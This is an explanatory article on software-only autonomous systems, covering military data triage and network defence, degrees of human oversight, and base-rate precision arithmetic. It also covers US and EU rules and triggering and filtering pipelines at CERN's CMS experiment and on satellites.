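# Autonomous systems that exist only as software: data triage and network defence

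## What is an autonomous system that exists only as software?

Some autonomous systems consist only of software, which takes in data, selects a response and carries it out inside a computer or network. One might run on a surveillance aircraft whose cameras collect far more high-resolution video than the radio link can send to the ground. The software examines the images as they arrive, sends an analyst the small part that probably shows something of military interest, and holds back the rest. Another might run on a computer network, inspect passing packets (the small units in which data travel), and drop those it classifies as hostile before they reach their destination.

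The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended ten projects in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), including one for data triage (onboard autonomy for sensing) and one for network defence (an automated cyber-response). For the sensing project it proposed spending $80 million over three years on software that would fly on an unmanned aircraft the size of a business jet, rank the sensor data and transmit what mattered to the mission. Part of the reason was the number of analysts needed. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of an earlier Board study, puts that number in 2012 at nineteen for each 24-hour drone orbit, and up to 2,000 once aircraft carried wide-area sensors.

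The cyber-response project would build on Tutelage, a system that already protected the Pentagon's unclassified network by inspecting more than three million packets a second. The Board credited Tutelage with preventing hundreds of millions of attacks over five years. It gave that figure without a count of the harmless traffic stopped by mistake, so the figure doesn't show how often Tutelage was wrong.

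### Automated and autonomous

The Board defined autonomy as a delegation in which someone hands a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act "within specific boundaries", so an autonomous program is still limited in what it may do. The Board added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes preferred the term "autonomous capabilities".

Under the Board's definition, an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. An automated system, by contrast, follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation.

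Autonomous systems can also be distinguished by where they operate. Autonomy at rest operates in software, and the Board's examples include planning tools and expert advisory systems. Autonomy in motion has a presence in the physical world, as robots and self-driving vehicles do. Amazon's recommendation engine is autonomy at rest, and its line that packs books for shipment is autonomy in motion. Despite the name, autonomy at rest may work very fast. The Board noted that the US payment-card industry was monitoring more than 1,200 transactions a second and picking out fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds.

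Firewalls, the programs that decide which traffic may enter a network, illustrate the difference between automated and autonomous systems. A fixed rule that blocks everything from a listed address is automated, because the same input always gives the same output and nobody has delegated any choice to the rule. An autonomous program might instead learn what normal traffic looks like, estimate how far a new connection departs from it, and choose whether to record the connection, slow it, cut it off or isolate the computer it came from.

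Much real software falls somewhere between automated and autonomous. For example, a detector might learn from data which traffic is hostile but be able to respond only by dropping the packet. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a framework for using AI in security work, distinguishes the two by adaptation, the ability to fit behaviour to situations that nobody programmed. By that test the detector is arguably autonomous. It meets the Board's test only weakly, because it chooses between "pass" and "drop" and cannot compose courses of action. The Board did not always follow its own definitions either. The project it named "automated" cyber-response would generate several options against an attack, check them against law and rules of engagement, and rank them, which is autonomy by the Board's definition.

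Autonomy is better treated as a matter of degree. *Self-Healing by design* (2026), a paper on software that keeps computer systems running through an attack, uses a scale of three levels. At the low level, the software mainly keeps logs and is not allowed to interfere with operations. At the medium level, it makes limited configuration changes on its own and needs a person's approval for several others. At the high level, it changes the configuration, and even predefined rules, without human intervention.

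A vendor's marketing is a poor guide to a system's level of autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) cites XBOW, a tool that searches for security flaws. Its maker advertised it as "fully autonomous" and as needing no human input, but people still had to check its 1,060 findings to remove mistakes.

### Sense, decide, act

The Board sorted the technologies behind autonomy into four groups, which it named sense, think/decide, act and team. "Team" covers cooperation with people and with other machines. The other three form a cycle that the software repeats for as long as it runs.

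In network defence, sensing means collecting telemetry, the stream of logs and measurements that computers and networks produce about their own activity. A program that sits inline, in the path of the traffic, also reads the traffic itself. To decide what to do, the program commonly scores how likely an event is to be hostile, then compares the score with a threshold or weighs the possible responses. Acting means dropping a packet, isolating a computer or suspending an account. The program then senses again, and its new data include the effects of its action.

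The onboard filter goes through the same cycle. It senses by reading the cameras. It then decides in up to three stages, identifying what is in view, how those things relate to one another, and what danger they pose. The Board called these stages refinement of the object, of the situation and of the threat. The filter acts by transmitting or by staying silent. Staying silent is an easily overlooked action, but it affects the picture that people on the ground form of an area. The Board's table of "act" technologies lists only physical abilities such as navigation, strength and dexterity, so it suits a robot better than a program whose entire output may be a choice to send or withhold an image.

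### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much a person is involved in each turn of this cycle. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied them to weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human input.

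*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the terms to security software and defines them more exactly. When a person is in the loop, the software prepares an action and executes it once the person has approved that particular action. When a person is on the loop, they authorise in advance a set of reversible actions with limited consequences, which the software can then take freely. The person can veto or halt it in real time and audits a sample of its actions afterwards. When people are out of the loop, they learn of an action after the fact or never.

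Whether a supervisor is on the loop or out of it depends on whether there is time to intervene. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if it had a nominal supervisor but the supervision was too limited to matter. By the same reasoning, a supervisor of Tutelage is on the loop for its policy, because they can correct a bad rule or switch the system off. They are out of the loop for individual packets, because at three million packets a second they cannot veto what happens to any one of them.

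The onboard filter divides in another way. The analyst decides what to do about the images that arrive, and so appears to be in the loop. Nobody is in the loop for the images that the filter holds back, unless someone goes through the recordings later. (The Board did want the data kept, though its purpose was to recalibrate and retrain the software.)

People still usually approve each action that newer AI tools take. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study whose participants included people from the energy industry and defence surveillance, found near-universal agreement that a human in the loop is the present default. Many participants expected a move to human on the loop as confidence grows. A revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 also envisions AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees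 Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Security operations centres are the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys work on software for these teams and concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations. Some practitioners require human approval only for dangerous steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of instructions for software agents and found that 36% of them required human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in a live system.

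American military policy leaves this choice largely open for software. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it covers neither a network defence program nor a filter on an unarmed surveillance aircraft. The rule may change, since AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 orders an updated directive. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) also describes disagreement in the field over what "autonomous weapons" means.

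### Four outcomes and the base rate

Whatever role a person plays, much depends on how often the software is right. In the simplest case, the software makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an event is hostile or whether an image is worth sending. This decision has four possible outcomes. In threat detection, a true positive is a real threat that the software flags, a false positive is a harmless item that it flags, a false negative is a real threat that it misses, and a true negative is a harmless item that it leaves alone.

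Four ratios describe the results:

- Recall is the share of real items that the software flags: true positives divided by all real items.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: false positives divided by all harmless items.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real: true positives divided by everything flagged.
- The base rate is the share of real items among all the items examined.

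People often confuse precision with recall, but the two can differ greatly when the base rate is low. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 10 hostile events and 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 1%.

| | Hostile (10) | Harmless (999,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | about 1,000 |
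| Not flagged | 0.1 | about 998,990 |

The detector catches nearly all the hostile events, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless ones (0.1% of nearly a million). Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 9.9 divided by about 1,010, or roughly 1%.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

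When *b* is tiny, (1 − *b*) is almost 1, and *f* dominates the denominator. Perfect recall would leave precision in the example at about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would raise precision to about 50%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of the events correctly.

Axelsson (2000) brought the base-rate argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that together wrote 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each of which touched ten records. The base rate was therefore 2 in 100,000. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision was only 66% even with perfect recall, and 58% with a more realistic recall of 70%. At a false-positive rate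 of 1 in 1,000, precision fell to about 2%.

Axelsson's second premise was that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. No experiments on security staff existed, so he inferred this from research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. This premise is weaker than the arithmetic, and it applies only where a person reads the alarms. Software that acts alone keeps acting on false alarms, and in the example above it would cut off about a thousand harmless connections a day.

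The result also depends on whether one counts events or intrusions. An intrusion that leaves many traces raises the base rate, and if all ten hostile events in the example belong to one intrusion, catching one of them may be enough. Axelsson granted that his assumption about how few records an attack touches is less suited to detectors that learn a user's normal behaviour and look for departures from it. Counting by intrusion improves recall but does not remove the thousand false alarms. Erbacher et al. (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives.

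Designers can also raise the base rate. If a first check that takes little compute removes 99% of the harmless events and keeps all ten hostile ones, the detector faces about 10,000 events, raises about 10 false alarms, and reaches a precision near 50%. This holds only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The same harmless events may well trigger both stages, which would shrink the gain.

The same arithmetic applies to triage, the sorting of data so that only part of it or the most urgent part reaches a person, but the priorities differ. A false positive uses some bandwidth and a moment of the analyst's time, while a false negative may be the one image that mattered. The Board therefore stated its goal for the onboard filter as a recall figure, a likelihood above 90% that the transmitted stream would include target information. It set no figure for precision, but the filter's output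 had to fit within whatever communication capacity survives in a contested area, which limits how many false positives it can send.

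## How does software autonomy differ from a robot's?

Robots and software can meet the same definition of autonomy. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015), a white paper on military robots, uses a definition that covers any machine, "whether hardware or software", that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it. This definition is looser than the Defense Science Board's, since a fixed firewall rule would meet it.

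Autonomous software and robots suit different problems. The Defense Science Board listed six difficulties that autonomy can ease: the need for rapid decisions, large or varied data, intermittent communications, complex coordination, danger, and long missions. Danger and long missions mostly favour robots, which can go where a soldier would be at risk and stay longer than a crew could, while rapid decisions and large volumes of data mostly favour software.

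### Speed and physical limits

A robot's mass, as well as its computer, limits how fast it can act. A car at 50 km/h that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs two seconds and about 14 metres to stop, however quickly its software decides to brake. In those two seconds Tutelage, the Pentagon's network defence system, would inspect six million packets and could drop any of them. Dropping a packet involves no physical movement, so the action takes little longer than the decision. A slow-moving machine, however, gives people nearby a moment to step aside or press a stop button.

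Arkin and Sukhatme's survey of military robots shows how much the robots' surroundings limit them. Small ground robots must cope with varied terrain, weather and seasons. Flying robots need more range and endurance, and sensors that draw less power. Robots that scout underground have poor communications, no GPS signal and little room to manoeuvre.

Software doesn't have to deal with terrain or weather, but it does need processors, memory and electricity. At three million packets a second, a single processor would have a third of a microsecond for each packet, or about 1,000 clock cycles at 3 GHz. That is enough for a simple check but not an elaborate one, so engineers divide the traffic among many processors or run the slow checks on only a small part of it. The aircraft's power supply limits how much the onboard filter can examine, and the radio link limits how much the filter can send.

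### Many copies, one update

Copies of a defence program cost almost nothing to make, run on similar computers in thousands of organisations, and can all receive the same file within an hour or so. If the file itself triggers a fault, the copies fail together, as when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. Robots can share a fault too, because their maker can send one update to a whole fleet. But the maker has to build and deliver each robot, and a fault in the shared program usually does harm only when a particular robot meets the conditions that trigger it.

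Suppose 10,000 computers run a defence program that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about ten computers fail each day, and more than thirty almost never fail on the same day. If all the copies fail for the same reason at the same moment, all 10,000 computers fail on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. Both cases average ten failures a day, so a supplier who publishes only an average failure rate conceals the difference.

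Spare equipment also doesn't protect against shared faults. A hospital whose main and spare computers each fail one day in a thousand would lose both on one day in a million if the failures were independent, but on one day in a thousand if they were shared.

### What can be undone

People can reverse much of what defence software does, but they cannot reverse a self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian. An administrator who learns that a program has blocked a legitimate connection can remove the block. The administrator can also restore a harmless file that the program has moved into quarantine, a locked area of the disk.

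Removing a block does not undo the delay it caused. If a blocked connection holds up a laboratory result for four hours, restoring the connection does not recover that time. Some failures to act also have permanent effects. If a program fails to stop an attacker from copying a confidential file, cutting the connection afterwards does not retrieve the copy.

Data triage has the same problem in a more severe form, because the filter may cause permanent loss in ordinary operation. Suppose an aircraft's cameras produce one gigabyte a second and the aircraft carries ten terabytes of storage. The storage fills in less than three hours, so on a ten-hour flight the recorder must overwrite old images or stop saving new ones. If the filter neither transmitted nor saved an image of a vehicle on a road at noon, correcting the filter later cannot recover it, whereas a warehouse robot that skips a box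 by mistake can go back for it.

Reversibility therefore depends largely on what the system keeps. Engineers can design it to quarantine a suspect file instead of deleting it, and to store a withheld image instead of discarding it. Storage costs money and adds weight, though, and both are tightly limited on an aircraft.

### Who notices an error

A software system's mistakes can be harder to notice than a robot's. Passers-by see a delivery robot stuck across a pavement and complain. If a network program wrongly blocks a customer's connection, the customer sees a page that fails to load and probably blames the website. The program logs the event as an attack it stopped, so the error counts as a success unless somebody traces a complaint back to that log entry.

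A withheld image leaves even less evidence, because the analyst sees no gap where it would have been. Errors of omission can also go unnoticed in physical systems. A mine-clearing vessel that misses a mine looks the same as one that has done its job, until a ship sets the mine off. Some software errors are impossible to overlook, such as a crash that stops thousands of computers.

The Board recommended designs that let people determine whether a deployed system is working reliably and "within its envelope of competence". Somebody would have to examine a sample of the images the filter withheld and of the connections the network program blocked. Such monitoring is not assured. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials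 who were building ten AI weapons and tools, some of them for processing surveillance. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

### Opponents who adapt

Whether an autonomous system has opponents depends on its task, not on whether it is software or a robot. A network defence program faces people who learn which attacks it stops and then change their methods, while a warehouse robot has no such enemy. Many other robots do, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure. Opponents of the onboard filter can hide vehicles under nets, or set out decoys that use up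 the radio link's capacity with false finds.

Opponents of autonomous software do have one advantage, because they can experiment on it easily. An attacker can install a commercial defence product on a private computer and try a thousand variants of an attack against it overnight. To test its decoys, an army has to build them, place them where the aircraft will fly, and guess from the enemy's behaviour whether they worked.

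### Is a system without a body safer?

Software cannot hit anyone, but that alone does not make it safer than a robot. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h carries about 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy, which in a crash goes into the car and whatever it strikes. A program that drops a packet releases no comparable energy.

Software is also cheaper to test. Engineers can copy the program, run it on last month's recorded traffic, and compare its decisions with what they know about that month. If the copy crashes, they restart it. A robot eventually needs physical trials, which wear out parts, require a site and a crew, and can injure someone.

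A standard statistical rule shows how large this advantage can be. If a program makes no errors in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*. The same reasoning applies to errors over time, so three days of recorded traffic without a false block would support the claim that the program makes at most one a day. A car maker would have to drive its cars 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show, with the same confidence, that they have at most one per 100 million kilometres.

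Speed offsets some of this advantage. A system that makes no errors on one million test packets could still have an error rate of three in a million. At three million packets a second, that could mean nine wrongly dropped packets every second.

Engineers can count a program's errors on recorded data only if someone knows which events were hostile. The recorded traffic must also resemble what the program will meet later, which is less likely when opponents adapt. Nor can a recording show the results of a new action. If the program being tested blocks a connection that the old program allowed, the recording still shows the traffic that followed when it was open, not what the user or attacker would have done instead. Robot engineers have the same problem. They can use old footage to test whether a car recognises a cyclist, but not how the cyclist reacts when the car swerves. Recordings are therefore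 better evidence of how well a system senses and decides than of what happens when it acts.

The main argument against the view that software is safer because it has no body is that people depend on the computers it can shut off. If a defence program isolates those computers, nurses have to look up allergies and doses in paper records, aircraft wait at their gates because airlines can't assign crews, and power companies can't monitor their lines. This can harm people hundreds of kilometres away, whereas a car endangers those near its path. Most of the people affected will suffer less than the victim of a collision, and hospitals and power companies have procedures for working without their computers. Those procedures come under much more strain when every hospital in a region needs them on the same day.

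Software has no body, so it cannot collide with people or objects, but it can still cause harm in other ways. A program with permission to isolate a power company's control computers could do far more damage than a robot vacuum cleaner. The argument that software is safe is strongest when few people depend on the computers it can reach and its copies do not all change at once.

### American rules for autonomous weapons

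Officials wrote many of the rules for autonomous machines with physical injury in mind, and some of those rules explicitly exclude defence software. The Department of Defense's weapons directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, excludes cyberspace capabilities in paragraph 1.1.b of its 2023 text. The first version, from 2012, had a slightly narrower exclusion for "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. No reliable public report of a new text had appeared by early October, so the 2023 directive is the latest known version. Its successor may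 treat software differently.

The exclusion has little to do with human approval of each action. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted about the older version, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. What cyberspace software escapes is a set of other duties:

- Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.
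- The weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They must repeat the review if the algorithms or the expected countermeasures change substantially.

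The third duty would be hard to apply to network defence because suppliers may change their detection methods every day. But the directive already exempts some comparable weapons from senior review. These include operator-supervised systems that protect staffed installations from sudden or massed attacks and target objects such as incoming missiles, not people. If the directive covered network defence, officials could extend the same exemption to it and still require the tests and the limits on time and area.

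The directive's aim of preventing "unintended engagements" helps to explain the exclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 text describes these as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to target. A wrongly blocked connection hardly fits that description, though one that shuts down a hospital's records comes closer because it can harm patients, even without any use of force.

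The onboard filter is outside the directive because its aircraft is unarmed. The same filter on an armed drone might well fall within the rules if it formed part of the weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, a filter that selects which possible targets an analyst sees might count as part of a weapon even on an unarmed aircraft.

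Other American rules do apply to this software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems, which is a separate matter from how much a defence program may do on its own. The Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets encourage real-time monitoring and cover surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, but they rest on a 2021 memo and lack the force of a department instruction. In the GAO survey that KJZZ described, four of the ten officials reported that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets.

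### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heavier duties, such as testing, risk management and documentation, on systems it classes as high-risk, which can include safety components of critical infrastructure. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but is not necessary for the system to function. Software that monitors water pressure is one example, but components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. A recital guides the interpretation of a law and does not impose duties itself, but the Commission has followed this one.

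Under the European Commission's guidance on the Act, software that looks for anomalies in the operation of an electricity grid, to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown, is in scope, but software that monitors the same grid's network traffic for cybersecurity is not. Both might use the same statistical method, and an error in either might affect the same control room. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, also reports a clear distinction between a "safety component" and a "cybersecurity component".

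The word "solely" leaves some room for dispute. A program that detects intrusions and also shuts down a pump to prevent an explosion would have a safety purpose too, and would probably lose the exclusion. Much depends on how its provider describes it, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of EU amendments published on EUR-Lex, ties a system's "safety function" to the purpose the provider determines. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

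The European Commission gives less weight to stated purposes in its examples for products. Its guidance counts software that aims chemical sprays at farmland as a safety component, even if the maker intends only to save chemicals, because a mistake could endanger people nearby. Yield-forecasting software inside a drone or robot does not count, since its failure would endanger nobody. In these examples, the classification depends on the possible harm, not on whether the software has a body. By that test, a network defence program would count if its mistakes could disable a power company's control computers.

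The cybersecurity exclusion may also be narrower than it looks, because products can separately become high-risk under the EU's product safety laws. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. That document predates the Omnibus, so its interpretation may no longer hold.

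According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the US Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health, safety or critical infrastructure. Because the definition depends on effects, a network defence program could qualify whatever its maker called it. The rule binds only the department's own use of AI, and the revised version lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

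## How does software choose which sensor data a person sees?

Triage software passes data through several steps, each of which leaves less for the next. Particle detectors, satellites, military intelligence systems and security teams use roughly the same sequence, but they treat the data they reject very differently.

### The steps of a triage pipeline

Suppose the cameras on a surveillance aircraft produce 100,000 image tiles an hour, where each tile is a small square cut from a larger picture. Those tiles already reflect a choice of where to point the cameras, because a camera pointed at one valley records nothing in the next.

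A fast filter then removes tiles that probably need no closer look, such as those that match the previous picture of the same place. If 10,000 tiles remain, a slower model, usually a neural network, examines each one. At 0.3 seconds a tile, this takes 50 minutes. Without the filter, the model would need more than eight hours for each hour of images, and the aircraft's backlog would grow during the flight.

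The model that needs more computing power gives each tile a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to show a vehicle. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance. A model trained on a collection in which half the tiles showed vehicles will usually score tiles too high over a desert, where far fewer tiles show vehicles. Engineers can correct the scores if they have enough labelled tiles from similar terrain.

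The software then sends the analyst either every tile whose score exceeds a threshold or only the highest-ranked tiles. It can delete the rest, store them where someone could look later, or put them lower in the analyst's queue.

Ranking a tile low in the queue may have the same effect as archiving it. If 300 tiles arrive each day and the analyst reads the 200 with the highest scores, the other 100 are ranked the next day with 300 new ones, so the analyst may never see the lowest-ranked tiles.

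### How review capacity sets the threshold

In theory, the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a vehicle does 1,000 times as much harm as using an analyst's time on one tile, the analyst should look at every tile with at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of showing a vehicle. That rule often selects more tiles than analysts can review, so the number of analysts or the capacity of the radio link sets the threshold instead.

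With *N* items, base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the software flags this many items, which must not exceed the review capacity *C*:

*N* × (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*) ≤ *C*

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them hostile, suppose the analysts can review 200. If the software catches nine of the hostile events, the analysts can review at most 191 false alarms, so *f* cannot exceed about 0.019%. Engineers raise the threshold until the software meets that limit, and accept whatever recall remains. If traffic doubles but the number of analysts does not, *f* must fall by about half. Engineers then have to raise the threshold again, which usually lowers recall even though the attacks are no harder to detect.

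On a busy day, a fixed threshold lets more items into the analyst's queue, which may overflow. A ranking keeps the queue the same length but raises the score an item needs to enter it, so the analyst may never see an item that would have been near the top a day earlier.

### How recall falls across several stages

Each stage can lose relevant items, and later stages cannot recover them. If three stages each keep 95% of the relevant items that reach them, the pipeline keeps 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If an analyst at the end recognises 90% of those, the analyst identifies about 77% of the original relevant items.

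Multiplying the shares of real items that each stage keeps gives the exact overall share only if engineers measure each stage on the items that reach it. If they test each stage separately on the full set of real items, the overall share depends on whether the stages miss the same items. Three stages that all miss the same 5% together keep 95%, while three that each miss a different 5% keep 85%.

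One reason to set the first filter loosely is that it has the least information, and later stages cannot recover data it wrongly discards. But a looser filter passes more data to the next model, which needs more computation per item, so the first threshold also depends on how much data that model can process.

### The trigger at CERN's CMS experiment

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring at the physics laboratory CERN, makes bunches of protons cross inside detectors such as the Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS). Its timing allows 40 million crossings a second, but some of the slots for bunches are empty, so the actual rate is about 30 million. Physicists call the record of one crossing an event. In 2024 an event contained an average of 57 overlapping proton collisions.

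CMS cannot store them all. A full event takes up about a megabyte, so 30 million a second would produce 30 terabytes every second. A system called the trigger selects events in two stages, which the CMS Collaboration's *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) describes with recent figures:

- The level-1 trigger consists of custom electronics. It uses coarse readings from the detectors that measure energy and those that detect muons (heavier relatives of the electron), takes about 4 microseconds, and passes on up to 110,000 events a second.
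- The high-level trigger is software on a farm of commercial processors. It runs fast checks first and leaves the expensive ones, such as reconstructing the path of each particle, until other checks have removed many events. In a typical 2024 run it kept roughly 7,000 events a second.

Together the two stages keep about one event in 4,300. The first decision takes 4 microseconds and a new crossing slot arrives every 25 nanoseconds, so the detector has to hold the data from about 160 slots during that time.

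*Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) describes several limits on what CMS can keep. Above about 100,000 events a second, the detector's readout would lose recording time without any benefit. In 2018 the processor farm could spend about 600 milliseconds on each event. The link to permanent storage, the computers that analyse new data within about 48 hours, and the disks and tapes also have limited capacity.

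These limits raise the thresholds for keeping an event. An event with a single photon generally entered the standard data only if the photon had at least 200 GeV of momentum perpendicular to the beam (110 GeV for some well-isolated photons). Light particles tend to leave less energetic traces, so physicists looking for them lose many of the events they want.

CMS found two ways to lower the thresholds. Data scouting stores only a summary of less than 10 kilobytes per event, already computed by the high-level trigger. Scouting lowered the single-photon threshold to 30 GeV. Data parking stores full events and postpones their analysis until computers are free. In 2023 the standard stream averaged 1,700 events a second, the parked stream 2,660 and the scouting stream 17,000.

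With scouting, physicists cannot return to the raw data if they later find a better way to analyse it. But it has produced results that the higher thresholds would have made much harder to reach. CMS used scouting data to observe, for the first time, a particle called the eta meson decaying into four muons, with about 50 such decays over a background of roughly 17.

Thresholds closely follow capacity, as one CMS selection shows. In 2012 the collider's beam intensity doubled, and CMS could not promptly process all the events with two low-momentum muons. It stored them for later and analysed them in 2013. After 2015, intensity and energy nearly doubled again, and CMS replaced this broad selection with narrower ones. It brought the broad selection back in 2022, when it had more computing power.

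#### Triggers that look for unusual events

Physicists wrote the level-1 trigger's 141 purpose-built algorithms to find particular kinds of event, so a new phenomenon that matches none of them would not be recorded. CMS therefore added two anomaly-detection triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which score how unusual an event is.

AXOL1TL and CICADA both derive from autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and then reconstruct it. Engineers train them on "zero bias" data, which CMS records regardless of what the event contains. The network reconstructs ordinary events well and unusual ones badly, so the size of its error can serve as an anomaly score. To save time, CICADA runs a small network trained to predict a larger one's score. AXOL1TL uses particles that the trigger has already identified, while CICADA uses energy readings from an earlier stage.

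The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two networks compute their scores in 50 to 80 nanoseconds. In 2024 the networks selected more than four billion events, including almost 740 million that no other level-1 algorithm would have selected. Vami's *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that these additional events used less than 1% of the level-1 rate.

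Engineers again set the thresholds according to capacity. They chose several settings, from "very tight" to "very loose", based on how many events a second each would accept. The collaboration says that controlling these rates made it practical to run the networks in a live detector. With the rate fixed, a better network is the main way to raise recall. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that, at equal rates, the version of AXOL1TL introduced in 2025 kept more events from most simulated new-physics signals than its predecessor did.

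The networks are biased towards events with many particles and high energy, which the older algorithms typically collect anyway. Their scores also shift when the beam or the detector changes, so engineers must monitor and retrain the networks. AXOL1TL picked out known particles, such as the Z boson, without any description of them, but neither trigger has yet produced evidence of a new particle. CERN's ATLAS experiment is at an earlier stage. Giacalone reports that its first anomaly trigger accepts one event a second at level 1, against a target of 500.

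CMS deletes the events its trigger rejects, and Vami writes that "an event rejected online can never be recovered". Physicists can tolerate this partly because they draw conclusions from large samples, not single events. If they know that the trigger keeps 80% of some kind of event, they can correct for the missing 20%. To estimate these percentages, CMS also runs triggers with looser requirements and keeps a fraction of the events that pass, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026). This kind of correction doesn't help an analyst who needs one particular image of a missile launcher.

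### Satellites that filter their own images

An Earth-observation satellite can send data only while it has a link to the ground. A ten-minute contact at 100 megabits a second carries 7.5 gigabytes. If the satellite has taken 30 gigabytes of pictures since its last contact, it can send a quarter of them.

Satellite software can leave out images spoiled by clouds. Φ-sat-1, a European Space Agency mission, used a small neural network to find these images before transmission. *Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) calls this the first demonstration of AI on board a satellite. It also describes CloudScout, a detector that discards cloudy pixels and identifies clouds with 92% accuracy.

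A scientist cannot tell from accuracy alone how many useful images such a filter loses. Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 pictures, of which 330 are clear, and the filter classifies 920 correctly. The 80 errors could all be cloudy pictures that the filter let through, which would only waste transmission time, or they could all be clear pictures that it rejected, which would lose almost a quarter of the clear ones.

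Other satellite systems compare new images with old ones. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026), a paper on filtering in orbit, describes software that sends only the regions that have changed. Another system ranks image tiles to fit a transmission limit and keeps compressed descriptions of earlier images on board for comparison. The paper also notes that unreliable decisions on board degrade the data that engineers on the ground need to maintain the model. If a filter rejects images of a kind it handles badly, the engineers receive few examples to correct it with.

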